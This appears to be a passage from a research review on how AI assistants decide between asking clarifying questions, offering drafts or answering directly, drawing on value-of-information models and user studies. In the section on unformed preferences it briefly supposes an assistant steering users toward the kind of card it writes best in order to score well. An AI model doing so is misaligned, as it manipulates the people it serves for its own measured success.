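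Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared REVOIR, their value-of-information method, with methods that aim to reduce uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the model, the uncertainty-reducing methods gave answers about as correct as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

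### What if the user can fix the card?

So far, the example has assumed that the user is stuck with a card in the wrong tone. With a chatbot, they can usually type "funnier, please" and get another one. If having to do this lowers the card's value to them by *r*, a miss is worth 1 − *r*. The first version of the example effectively sets *r* at 0.8, and the table compares that with a much lower *r*.

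| Reply | A miss is worth 0.2 | Repair costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the sincere card | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Offer two drafts | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Offer three drafts | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ask, and the user can always answer | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Ask, and the user can answer half the time | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Ask, and the user can never answer | 0.45 | 0.70 |

With these numbers, asking beats committing only when *a* × *r* is more than 0.3, where *a* is the share of users who can answer the question and *r* is the penalty for a repair. When *r* is 0.3, asking can at best tie with committing, and only if every user can answer. This is because a correction gives the assistant the same information as an answer, but only the users who dislike the first card have to supply it. Without the option of asking, committing is best when *r* is below a third, two drafts are best when it is between a third and a half,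 and three are best when it is above a half. OpenAI's advice to "take a stab" at most requests makes sense if its users can repair most misses easily.

Research on search engines supports the same reasoning. *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search* (Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas, 2022) compared a system that asks clarifying questions before showing results with one that shows results first. In its models, the right amount of feedback depends on how much it improves the next search and how much effort it takes the user to give. *Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search* (2021) started with estimates of effort based on a user study and then varied them. When a new search took little effort, clarifying first was better only for people who looked at fewer than two results, while everyone else did better by searching again, even if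 some of their searches were poor.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether assistants take into account that users can correct a wrong answer. One method, REVOIR, estimates the value of asking a question and of answering and then being corrected. In one version of the test, the assistant's first answer was final, and in the other a simulated user could correct it. With a small Llama model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were allowed, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. That total rose for every other method in that comparison. Real users may correct less reliably than the simulated one, which had the intended meaning and checked each answer against it. Someone who asks a factual question can easily miss that the answer fits a different reading of it, but is unlikely to miss that a card is in the wrong tone.

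The calculation assumes that a draft in the wrong tone is easy to fix, which requires the user to say what is wrong and not just notice it. Suppose they can only say "not that", and each rejection lowers the value of the result by 0.3. Trying a sincere draft, then a funny one, then a mixture has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.79. Offering two drafts at the start is still worth 0.84, because if the user rejects both, the assistant can infer that they want a mixture. Two drafts are therefore best for this user, while committing to one is best for a user who can explain what they want changed.

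### Drafts as a kind of question

*Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) proves that offering options and asking questions are closely related. The paper studies a system that shows a user a set of products and learns which one the user prefers. The set's value as a recommendation is the value of the product the user picks, and its value as a question is the value of the best product the system could recommend after learning that choice.

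Viappiani and Boutilier proved that recommending products well doesn't conflict with learning what the user wants. For a set of a given size, the best set to recommend is also the best set to ask about, and its value is the same either way. A system therefore doesn't need to include odd products that the user is unlikely to buy in order to learn more.

In *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020), a question is a set of products from which the user picks one. The longer proof depends on replacing each product in the set with the one the system would recommend next if the user picked it. A user choosing among these recommendations does at least as well as a system choosing for them. The new set is therefore at least as good a recommendation as the old set was a question, so no question of this kind can be worth more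 than the best set of recommendations.

The same reasoning applies to an ordinary question with a few possible answers. After asking "Should it be sincere?", the assistant would write a sincere card if the answer was yes and a funny card if it was no. Before subtracting the user's effort, the expected value is 0.84, the same as showing the user both cards. Asking the user to choose among three tones and showing all three cards are also equal, at 1. The two replies in the example differ in how much effort they require from the user and whether the user can answer.

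This doesn't work for a question about a shared memory, because the assistant can't show a card for every possible answer.

The theorem also doesn't favour every set of drafts. In the example, a sincere card is the best single choice, but three sincere cards are no more likely to include the right tone than one. The set of three is worth 0.60 minus 0.20 for the extra reading, or 0.40. Viappiani and Boutilier make the same point about systems that list the products with the highest individual scores, which in general don't form the best set.

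The proof assumes that the user wants a single item, has a fixed utility function, and always picks the best item in the set. It also covers only the next question. Viappiani and Boutilier relaxed the assumption of perfect choice. If the user has the same small chance of picking each of the inferior items, the result still holds for sets up to a given size. If users are more likely to confuse items of similar value, the best set to recommend is still close to the best question, and the researchers calculated a limit on how much worse it can be.

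When users make mistakes, adding options can make a set worse. In a simulation with such users and 187 rental properties, the value of the sets built by one method peaked at eight options and then slowly declined, even though the simulation did not count the effort of reading the options.

Real users can also say what they would change. A user who says "Like the second one, but shorter, and leave out the tractor" gives the assistant much more information than one who only chooses between two cards. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that such open-ended criticism is hard to model precisely, so their theorem may understate what an assistant can learn from showing drafts.

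### Where do the probabilities come from?

The example gave the assistant a 50% belief that the user wanted the sincere card. LookOut learned its probabilities from email. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar, and it could keep learning from its user's actions. Newer methods usually rely on the language model itself. Dong and colleagues have the model state a probability for each possibility. In their tests on ambiguous questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a model propose five things the user might mean and then score how well each fits the conversation. They avoid using the probabilities that the model assigns to words, because typos and text length can change them.

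Rough probabilities are often good enough. If the user has an 80% chance of being able to answer and can't fix a wrong draft, asking is better than committing whenever the chance that the user wants a sincere card is below about 77%. An assistant that put that chance at 40% or 65% would ask in either case. Overconfidence is more harmful, because an assistant that put the chance at 95% would expect committing to be worth 0.96 and would see no reason to ask or offer other drafts, even though the card would really be worth 0.60 on average.

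Dong and colleagues tested a method based on these estimates with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It matched or beat the best of several carefully tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, but fell behind in the guessing games when the penalty for each question was high. At the highest penalty, Gemini lost 0.96 points with the method, while an assistant that never asked broke even. The method allows a question only when the predicted gain exceeds the penalty, so with accurate probabilities it should do at least as well on average as never asking. Gemini's estimates of how much the answers would help were probably too high. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

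Another way to estimate uncertainty is to have a model answer the same request several times and measure how much the answers vary. This method is particularly unreliable for creative work. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that standard measures of uncertainty rise when a question has many good answers, which can look like a lack of knowledge. The measures fall when the request is ambiguous, because models tend to settle on one reading and answer confidently. A model that writes ten good cards with different wording could therefore seem unsure when it isn't. If all ten are sincere, the results could also hide the chance that the user wanted a joke. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that developers should measure uncertainty over the possible meanings of a request, not over the answers.

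Even a model with useful beliefs may not act on them. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models followed instructions to place easily confused pieces. Three models asked more often when their stated beliefs were more spread out, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely to show that they reliably chose the right moments. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), Ali, Sieker and colleagues told three models that work with images and text to ask whenever they were unsure which object a speaker meant. Even in this simple game, the models often failed to recognise their uncertainty or to turn it into a suitable question.

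More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at reasoning efforts above "low". This is a good argument for calculating the value of a question explicitly, as REVOIR does, instead of leaving the decision to ask to the model's general judgment.

Knowing what other people tend to want can also reduce the need for questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had REVOIR plan cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without examples of other users, it satisfied 49.5% of new users' preferences, about the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking roughly an eleventh as many questions. With such examples, it satisfied 56%.

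But assigning probabilities doesn't help with a reading the assistant hasn't considered. If it considers only sincere, funny and mixed cards, it gives no weight to the possibility that the user wants a limerick. An open question such as "What did you have in mind?" might reveal this, but the formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only the answers the assistant can foresee.

The chance that the user can answer is the most important number in the card example, but it gets the least attention. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' main model assumes a user who answers every question, although they also tested an inattentive one. Dong and colleagues use multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions and predict which option the user will select. Neither method compares asking a question with offering a set of drafts, the choice for which this number matters most.

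The values are also guesses. The example gives a match a value of 1 for every user, but one user may be delighted by the right card and another only mildly pleased. Boutilier warns in a footnote that averaging over possible utility functions makes sense only if they share a common scale, and suggests that readers worried about this think of utilities as amounts of money. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, although a tenth question probably annoys people more than the first.

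### When there is no fixed preference to find

A user who has not yet formed a preference may form one partly by reacting to a draft. Better estimates would not be enough for this user, because the formula treats the reaction as evidence of what they already wanted. Boutilier also assumes that the user's utility function never changes, so questions can only reveal it.

Suppose a user would have been happy with any card, and the assistant shows them a sincere one and a funny one. The funny card makes them laugh, and now they would no longer be happy with any other kind. The sincere card was worth 1 by their earlier standard and is worth 0.2 by their new one. The formula doesn't specify which standard counts. If only the later standard counts, an assistant could earn a high score by steering people towards the kind of card it writes best.

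Viappiani and Boutilier accept that people often construct their preferences while making a decision, but they argue that systems still need ways to uncover those preferences, "whether constructed or revealed". This is a fair defence once a preference has settled. After the user has laughed at the funny card, for example, the assistant can use the usual method to estimate the value of asking whether the card should rhyme. The defence doesn't help the assistant decide which drafts to show first.

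A POMDP can represent a hidden state that changes, so a developer could extend Boutilier's model to let each draft alter the user's preferences. The developer would need evidence of how drafts change people's preferences, and would still have to decide whether to judge the result by what the user wanted before or after seeing the drafts.

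## How do clarifying questions affect the people who answer them?

Answering questions may change how people judge the result, an effect the value-of-information formula leaves out. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people. Those who answered questions first felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they checked the assistant's work less.

Each participant used an assistant for three everyday decisions from a set of six: buying earbuds, a smart lock or a car, finding an apartment, planning a trip to New York, and arranging a dinner for friends. Half of the participants got a recommendation straight away, and the other half answered two questions first.

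Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with a preference the user hadn't stated. For example, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week but didn't say whether they would fit it themselves or pay someone to do it. The assistant asked about two of the three parts, giving two options for each and naming a drawback of each option. It chose at random wherever it hadn't asked.

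The researchers wrote the recommendations in advance so they could plant mistakes. Each participant saw one recommendation that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. The flawed paragraphs still followed the participant's preferences. For example, someone who chose to fit the lock themselves might read that doing so would be free, but that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so anyone who checked the recommendation against them could find the mistake. Participants then either accepted the recommendation or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request.

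The last column of the table shows whether the difference was statistically significant, which means that chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

| | No questions | Two questions | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, all responses | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, sound responses | 61% | 76% | Yes |
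| Accepted unchanged, flawed responses | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Left the flawed paragraph unmarked | 57% | 66% | No |
| Named the mistake in a request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed it | 50% | 40% | No |
| Opened at least one source | 46% | 37% | No |
| Felt the assistant understood them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Satisfied with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |

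The responses were about 200 words long, so 55 seconds is roughly enough time to read one once, with little left to check it against the requirements. People who had answered questions also spent less time on responses without mistakes, so the difference doesn't come only from the other group puzzling over mistakes.

The rise from 39% to 52% in acceptance of flawed responses may not be due only to missed mistakes, because people could also reject a response for reasons unrelated to its flaw. Without questions, the assistant had to guess what they preferred, and they asked for changes on grounds of taste in 19% of cases, compared with 11% after questions. The three rows about the mistake itself all suggest less careful checking after questions, but none of those differences is significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people accept more responses after answering questions,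 but weaker evidence that they miss more mistakes overall.

People who answered questions were also no worse at telling good responses from bad ones. They accepted sound responses at a rate 24 points higher than flawed ones, compared with 22 points in the other group. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any response, sound or flawed. The harm from this depends on how often the assistant is wrong, which in the experiment was two times out of three. If only one response in ten were flawed and the acceptance rates stayed the same, then for every hundred responses, asking questions would lead people to accept about 13 more sound ones and one more flawed one.

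### Mistakes close to the question

The stronger evidence that people checked less comes from within the group that answered questions. They accepted the response unchanged 60% of the time when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was in the part it hadn't asked about. They named the mistake 23% of the time when it was in a part with a question and 37% when it was in the part without one. Both differences are significant, and the figures for the part without a question are close to those for people who answered no questions.

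So a user who had told the assistant that they would fit the lock themselves was more likely to let the late bracket through, even though the question had just made them think about installation.

Zheng and colleagues explain this with grounding theory, which the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan set out in 1991. People in conversation can't be sure they understand each other perfectly, so they use questions, answers and acknowledgements to establish that they understand each other well enough for the purpose at hand, and then they move on. On this account, a user who answers a question and sees the answer reflected in the response treats that part of the task as settled. But the exchange settled only what the user wanted, not whether the bracket would arrive in time.

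Some of the ratings fit this explanation. People who answered questions reported fewer requirements to keep track of and less need to double-check. Their general trust in the assistant was about the same as the other group's, which suggests they saw the particular task as closer to finished. However, most of them agreed that being asked questions made them trust the final response more.

A simpler explanation is that the responses were a better fit for what participants wanted. Two of the three paragraphs followed the participant's answers to the assistant's questions, while the third followed a coin toss. Someone who dislikes a paragraph has a reason to read it closely and may then find the mistake. Zheng and colleagues accept that their experiment can't separate this from grounding, because under both explanations people would miss mistakes in the same places. They argue that fit alone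 may not explain why people felt less need to double-check the response as a whole. But the two paragraphs that fitted better could have raised people's opinion of the whole.

Fatigue is a less convincing explanation. Only 17% of those who answered questions agreed that it took extra effort, and they found evaluating the response no more demanding than the other group did. Fatigue should also have made people careless about all three parts. Fatigue or impatience could still explain some of the shorter reading time, and so could familiarity, because people had already read about the options in the questions.

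An experiment could separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting a recommendation that fits. It would give people recommendations that match their preferences, based on answers they gave weeks earlier, without asking them anything new. If a good fit is what makes people less cautious, they will accept recommendations from an assistant that correctly remembers their tastes as readily as from one that asks.

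Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants tell users which requirements they have checked, and recheck their own work wherever they have asked a question. The researchers haven't tested either remedy, but the second would take none of the user's time.

### Which questions do people want to answer?

The participants rated the two questions at about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. However, these questions were unusually good, because the researchers had GPT-5 write three for each part of a decision and kept the one they judged most likely to affect the recommendation.

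Sekulić et al. (2024), in *Estimating the Usefulness of Clarifying Questions and Answers for Conversational Search*, examined exchanges in which a search system had asked a clarifying question, and found that in 32% of them neither the question nor the answer was useful. For example, someone looking for information on hobby stores was asked whether they wanted to know the opening hours and said no. That answer ruled out only one of the dozens of things the person might have wanted to know.

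In another 53% of the exchanges, only the answer was useful. For example, a person who wanted information about computer programming was asked whether they were interested in a coding bootcamp, and replied that they wanted to know about careers for programmers. With only "yes" and "no" buttons, the person could not have said so. Glean, a workplace assistant, deals with this by offering two to four clickable answers to each question and a box for typing a different one.

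Studies of web search also support asking specific questions. Microsoft's search engine Bing shows some users a clarifying question with up to five clickable answers. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) used records of more than 74 million of these displays. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), an overview of the field, reports that people were more likely to engage with more specific questions. According to *A Survey of Conversational Search* (2024), later work found that longer, more positive and more subjective questions also drew more engagement. Clicks show that a question attracted people, but not that their answers improved anything.

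Asking a poor clarifying question can be worse than asking none. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) cites earlier findings that badly timed or inappropriate questions frustrate people. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which good questions led people to explore further and search better, while poor ones hindered them.

### Can people answer, and how often will they?

Even a question whose answer would change the result doesn't help if the user answers it wrongly. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) showed people a product and its description, then hid both and asked yes-or-no questions to identify the product. Although people had just read the description, they gave wrong answers 12% to 17% of the time and were unsure about 10% of the time.

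People's wrong answers made the rest of the conversation worse. When the system ignored these mistakes and used the correct answers, people answered 11 questions per product on average, and 14% said they had stopped because they were tired. When the system relied on what people told it, they answered 21 questions on average, 34% stopped because they were tired, and 22% stopped because the questions were irrelevant. A wrong answer therefore does more than cause one bad recommendation, because the system also uses it to choose its next questions.

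People answer clarifying questions much better when they know the subject well. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) studied an assistant that helps healthcare professionals search clinical databases. Of 42 clarifying exchanges, 40 settled what the user meant, 36 of them in a single round. A doctor who asks for "recent admissions" can say whether that means this week or this year, but might find it harder to say what tone they want in a retirement speech.

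The product study does not show that people will happily answer 11 questions about a Valentine's card. The participants were paid, each answer took them about five seconds, and they could see their progress because the system updated the set of products after every answer. Even so, about half said they would be willing to answer only six to ten questions.

People will answer several harder questions if they care about the result. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (*Towards Better Health Conversations*, 2025) interviewed people who had used chatbots for their own health concerns. Eight out of ten preferred a chatbot that asked at least four questions before answering over one that answered immediately and also asked questions. One participant compared the first chatbot to a doctor and found its requests for more information reassuring.

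In the researchers' next study, only one participant in ten directly answered the chatbot's questions. The chatbot's replies had become longer, with questions sometimes in the middle and sometimes at the end. Several people hadn't noticed the questions or thought they were optional, and one took them for "rhetorical questions". This complicates OpenAI's advice to draft and ask at the same time. That approach can work, since nine out of ten people in the first study answered questions from the chatbot that also gave immediate answers. But a question is more likely to go unanswered after a two-page travel plan than after a two-line draft.

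Asking several questions at once causes a similar problem. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots set up by teachers, describes a chatbot that asks four questions in one message and gets the reply "yes". Glean asks at most three questions and always offers a button to skip them. If the user skips, it uses reasonable defaults and shows in the result which questions the user skipped, so the user can still see where it made assumptions.

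Sayres and colleagues later compared a chatbot trained to ask about context with Google's standard Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 130 participants tried both on their own health questions. They found the context-seeking chatbot more helpful, more relevant and better at understanding their goals, but had no clear preference for which one to use in future. The context-seeking chatbot also showed its answers in a separate column, which may explain part of its advantage.

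### Letters, poems and new ideas

Shopping and travel tasks have requirements that a researcher can check, but most creative work does not. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience* (Tix, 2024), people requested short documents of their choice, including letters, reports and poems. The system asked three questions, then showed one draft that used the answers and one written without them, and did not say which was which. People preferred the draft that used their answers in 41 of 71 cases and the other in 25.

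The advantage shrank once people could ask for changes. In the 36 cases where they did, people ended up preferring the draft based on their answers 18 times and the other draft 13 times, which is not a significant difference. We would expect this from the calculation in the previous section if the drafts were easy to repair. However, the people who chose to revise may have differed from the rest, and with GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, people still preferred the draft based on their answers after revisions.

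Tix had expected questions to help mainly by clearing up ambiguity, but participants placed more value on those that made them think. Three quarters said the questions led them to consider their request in new ways. One said answering them would have been worthwhile "even if I were still writing the letter myself". Only a minority found the questions annoying, but 14 people left before finishing the study, and some of them may have been the most annoyed.

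Some good questions take effort to answer. When an assistant is helping to write a card, the user can answer "Should it rhyme?" in a second, but the answer may hardly improve the card. "What does he do that nobody else would find funny?" takes more thought and can bring out the one detail that makes the card worth sending. An assistant should spare users the effort of making choices they don't care about, but some of the effort of answering a good creative question is part of the writing.

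Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, tested whether answering an AI's questions helps people produce better ideas. They asked 486 people to invent new uses for the parts of a car, such as its cameras and sensors. In one group, the AI offered alternative ideas and then asked questions to help people develop the one they chose. In another, it rewrote a short idea for them. Experts from a car company rated both groups' ideas higher than those of people who had no AI, by 0.36 standard deviations for the group that answered questions and 0.55 for the group whose ideas were rewritten.

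Rewriting produced the larger improvement, but it also made people's ideas more alike and made the ideas feel less like their own. Answering questions avoided both problems but took considerably more mental effort. The researchers report that a second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, supported their findings.

After the questions, people did the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues saw. Maier and colleagues examined 20 conversations from each group and found that 90% of the people whose ideas the AI had rewritten accepted the new version unchanged, while those who answered questions all developed their ideas substantially. One person started with the idea of using car cameras for video calls and turned it into a security system after the AI mentioned that the cameras could see in the dark.

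The difference probably comes from who does the work after the question. In the smart lock experiment, people clicked two options and the assistant wrote the rest, so answering could feel like the end of their part. In the car experiment, people had to use their answers to write the idea themselves. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differed and the AI in the car experiment supplied ideas as well as questions. But it gives a reason to doubt that questions make people passive in general.

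Most people who ask a chatbot for a card want it to do the writing, which puts them closer to the buyers of smart locks. They would probably notice the wrong tone even if they barely checked the card, but they might not notice a broken requirement. For example, a user might want a wedding toast that leaves out the groom's first marriage. The assistant asks which story to build it around, and the user picks the one about the van that broke down in Wales. If the toast tells the story well but mentions that the groom's first wife was driving, the user may be too pleased with the story to object.

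A quick acceptance is also harder to interpret in creative work. Zheng and colleagues treat the fall in requests based on taste as a benefit of asking, which is reasonable when someone already knows what they want, such as whether to fit their own lock. But someone who does not yet know what they want from a poem might feel understood, accept the first version and never find out they would have preferred something else. According to *ProactGen* (2026), a paper on making videos with AI, users often realise only after watching the video that they left out details such as lighting or camera movement. Its method therefore makes a rough draft first and bases its questions on what the draft shows.

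## How can an assistant help users who do not yet know what they want?

A user who has not worked out what they want can still answer a question about it, but the answer may depend on how the assistant asks. Psychologists call such preferences constructed, because people build them while they are deciding. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed experiments in which equivalent ways of asking produced systematically different answers. Slovic thinks people tend to construct their preferences when a choice is important, complex or unfamiliar.

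Some of the evidence comes from a casino in Las Vegas, where Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In a typical pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people named their lowest selling price for each bet, about 88% asked more for the riskier one. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still put a higher price on the riskier one.

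When people name a price, they seem to focus on the size of the prize, because both are amounts of money. When researchers offered prizes such as a dinner for two instead of cash, reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other, fell from 41% to 24%. When people choose between two options, they seem to favour the one that is better on the most important quality, perhaps because that choice is easier to defend. In one study, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. When other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, only 4% of their answers implied the same choice.

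The format of a question could affect a Valentine's card in the same way. A user who has to pick between a tender card and a funny one may go by the quality that matters most to them, but the same user may settle on a compromise if asked to rate how funny the card should be from 1 to 10. The assistant would then write a different card. Simon et al. (2008) similarly sum up the research since Slovic's review as showing that people are often unsure of their preferences and change them as they decide.

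### Drafts can change the task

Designers often revise what they are trying to make while they are making it. In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) gave nine experienced industrial designers two and a half hours to design a litter system for a new Dutch train, and recorded them thinking aloud. One designer considered replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He then learned that the train's toilets already emptied through a hole onto the rails. This shocked him, and he decided to fix the toilets too. He then designed a container that would suck in and compress all the litter, and judges gave his design the highest mark for creativity.

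Dorst and Cross concluded that creative designers work out the problem and the solution together, rather than settling the problem first. A partial idea changes how they see the problem, which leads to a new idea. Donald Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), which they cite, had similarly described skilled professionals as framing a problem for themselves and reframing it after seeing what their first attempt does. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* (2013) found that problem and solution also regularly developed together in a design team, and that this was associated with expressions of uncertainty.

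For the card, this means a draft can do more than test a guess about tone. A user might ask for something romantic, read a draft about their wonderful year together, and realise that they want to apologise for a bad one. A question about tone would probably not have uncovered this. However, the designers were professionals used to questioning a brief, and someone who wants a card in ten minutes may just accept the draft.

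### What if the user's taste is stable?

People clearly have some lasting tastes. Someone who has hated sentimentality for thirty years, for example, had that dislike before a chatbot asked about it.

The experiments on bets partly support this objection. Economists who set out to discredit the reversals kept finding them, but two later teams eliminated them in markets where people made the choice repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. So practice can make preferences consistent, although the penalties may have taught people to be consistent without revealing what they had wanted.

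Slovic's claim is about complex or unfamiliar choices, so it is narrower than the objection assumes. Choosing a Valentine's card can be unfamiliar because few people get much practice at it, and their husbands may not give honest feedback. A stable taste also leaves a lot undecided, so a user who hates sentiment may still not know whether to joke about the snoring or the coffee. The assistant can treat the dislike as settled and help the user work out the rest.

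### Six ways to ask about the card

| Format | Example | What the user has to do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What do you want him to feel when he opens it?" | Find the words without help | Wishes and memories the assistant would not have guessed |
| Multiple choice | "Romantic, funny or a bit of both?" | Recognise the closest answer | A preference among qualities the assistant has named |
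| Comparison of two samples | "You snore like a tractor" beside "I even miss your snoring" | Read both and pick one | A preference the user cannot describe |
| Borderline case | "Would the snoring joke be all right if his mother might read it?" | Imagine the case and decide | Where a general rule stops applying |
| Slider or other control | A slider from "tender" to "teasing" | Judge a degree and learn what each position does | How much of a quality the user wants |
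| Reaction to a rough draft | Two unpolished lines with a gap for a memory | Notice what is wrong and say so | Problems that neither side had thought to ask about |

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of three of these formats. GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes, using open questions, yes-or-no questions, or borderline cases it made up. The topics were which articles people would like to read, when it is right to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences instead, and some labelled existing news articles. All 388 participants then judged new examples, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from what they had told it.

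GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than people's written descriptions in seven of ten comparisons, on a measure that also rewards learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three topics, though the study was too small to confirm the difference for stealing bread. The best format seemed to depend on the topic. Open questions worked particularly well for articles. Borderline cases were the only format that significantly improved predictions about email addresses, where the rules have many odd exceptions. People generally found yes-or-no questions and examples less demanding than writing a description.

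The written descriptions were sometimes wrong. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". A user who tells the assistant "no jokes" may likewise accept some jokes. An assistant that takes the rule literally would never discover this, but showing the user a borderline case or a sample might reveal it.

### Choosing from pictures

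Words are a poor way to specify some kinds of work, such as pictures. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, built a system that asks multiple-choice questions with a sample image for each answer. The images are designed to differ mainly in the feature the question is about, such as the lighting, so that the user can see what the choice would change. To pick the next question, the system scores each feature like this:

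score = α × *H*

Here, *H* is the system's uncertainty about which option the user will choose, and α is how much the feature affects the finished picture. Including α helps the system avoid questions whose answers are hard to predict but matter little.

The researchers gave 128 people up to 15 minutes each to design something, such as a logo, a poster or a dream interior. Half wrote and rewrote their own prompts, and the other half used the question system.

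| | Own prompts | Picture questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of how well the system helped them get what they had in mind (out of 28) | 18.2 | 21.8 |
| Attempts at the picture | 8.1 | 4.9 |

People rated the result 19.8% higher when they were asked questions, and they reported no significant difference in workload. But the count of attempts leaves out the sample images, and people answered about ten questions each. The ratings also measure how people felt about the result, and Zheng and colleagues found that questions make people feel better understood even when the recommendation contains a mistake. Nobody independently judged whether the pictures suited the people who asked for them.

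Participants described 53% of the questions as useful. One participant said, "The question about lighting made me realize I cared about that." Another started with a 21-word description of a bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed, and finished with a 160-word prompt that included pastel murals, pop art and strip lights under the furniture. Wen and colleagues present this as a sign that the questions helped people form preferences. But they acknowledge that their method assumes people already have preferences and only need help expressing them.

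### Sliders and rough drafts

A slider suits users who know which quality they want but not how much of it. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user can turn a word in their prompt, such as "funny", into a slider. The system compares how likely the model is to write each next word with and without "funny" in the prompt, then exaggerates or shrinks the difference:

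log *p*(slider at λ) = log *p*(without "funny") + λ × [log *p*(with "funny") − log *p*(without "funny")]

The word "funny" has no effect at λ = 0, its usual effect at λ = 1, and three times that effect at λ = 3, the top of the slider. When a model rated the results, moving the slider one step on a seven-point scale changed the rating by 0.61 points on average. Writing a number such as "formality: 2/7" in the prompt changed it by only 0.32 points per step.

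Twelve people used both this system and an ordinary chat to reproduce emails and explanations that the researchers had written. Their texts met an average of 3.61 of four criteria with the controls and 3.31 with the chat. They used sliders mostly for tone, on-off switches for including or leaving out content, and menus for the audience. One participant said that when they asked the chat for something shorter, it cut the text to 20% of its length, but they wanted 50%. Sliders also take some learning, and another participant had to try the maximum before they understood the middle positions.

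Participants rated the controls 6.0 out of 7 for helping them discover new preferences, and the chat 3.1. This doesn't show that sliders help people work out what they want, because the matching task had a fixed target and so left no preference to discover. The system could also suggest qualities to add to a prompt, a feature that all twelve participants valued and the chat lacked. Zhang and colleagues leave controlled tests on poetry and fiction to later work. Preferences in those genres are harder to break into separate qualities.

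A rough draft also helps because people can see that it isn't finished. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) showed ten people polished web pages made by AI and asked what they would change. The participants suggested 332 changes, but several said a finished look would normally have stopped them from considering any. One participant struggled to imagine anything better after seeing a finished page, and found that elaborate visuals limited their imagination more than plain text did. The effect may therefore be weaker for a written card, but an assistant could still send two lines and a gap instead of a complete card with a greeting and a signature.

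The researchers then built a system with twelve ways of drawing out preferences, including questions before the page appeared, rough sketches, empty slots, alternative layouts, and tags on details the system had assumed. Twelve people used it in 36 sessions to make pages for learning, writing and planning. They acted on 139 of the 330 prompts they saw (42%), and on 47% of the rough sketches. Alternative layouts were the most popular technique, and the least popular was a squiggle that showed the system was unsure without proposing anything.

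Participants said that 63% of the preferences they rated had not been on their minds until they saw a prompt. They also welcomed the prompts they ignored about as much as the ones they acted on. Some had looked at an alternative and decided they preferred what they had, which is also a way of finding out what they want. But the study didn't test a version of the system without prompts, so it can't show that the prompts led to better pages.

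### Does the assistant create the taste it finds?

The user who discovered that they cared about lighting may have cared all along, or the question may have made them care. The study can't show which happened, and the user can't tell either. The simulated users in *DiscoverLLM* would not help answer this, because their preferences never change.

People can also think an idea is their own when someone else prompted it. All nine of Dorst and Cross's designers thought of collecting newspapers separately from other litter, and they were convinced it would beat any competitor. The information sheets they could ask for mentioned newspapers in several places. An assistant that keeps mentioning snoring could have the same effect on everyone who asks for a card.

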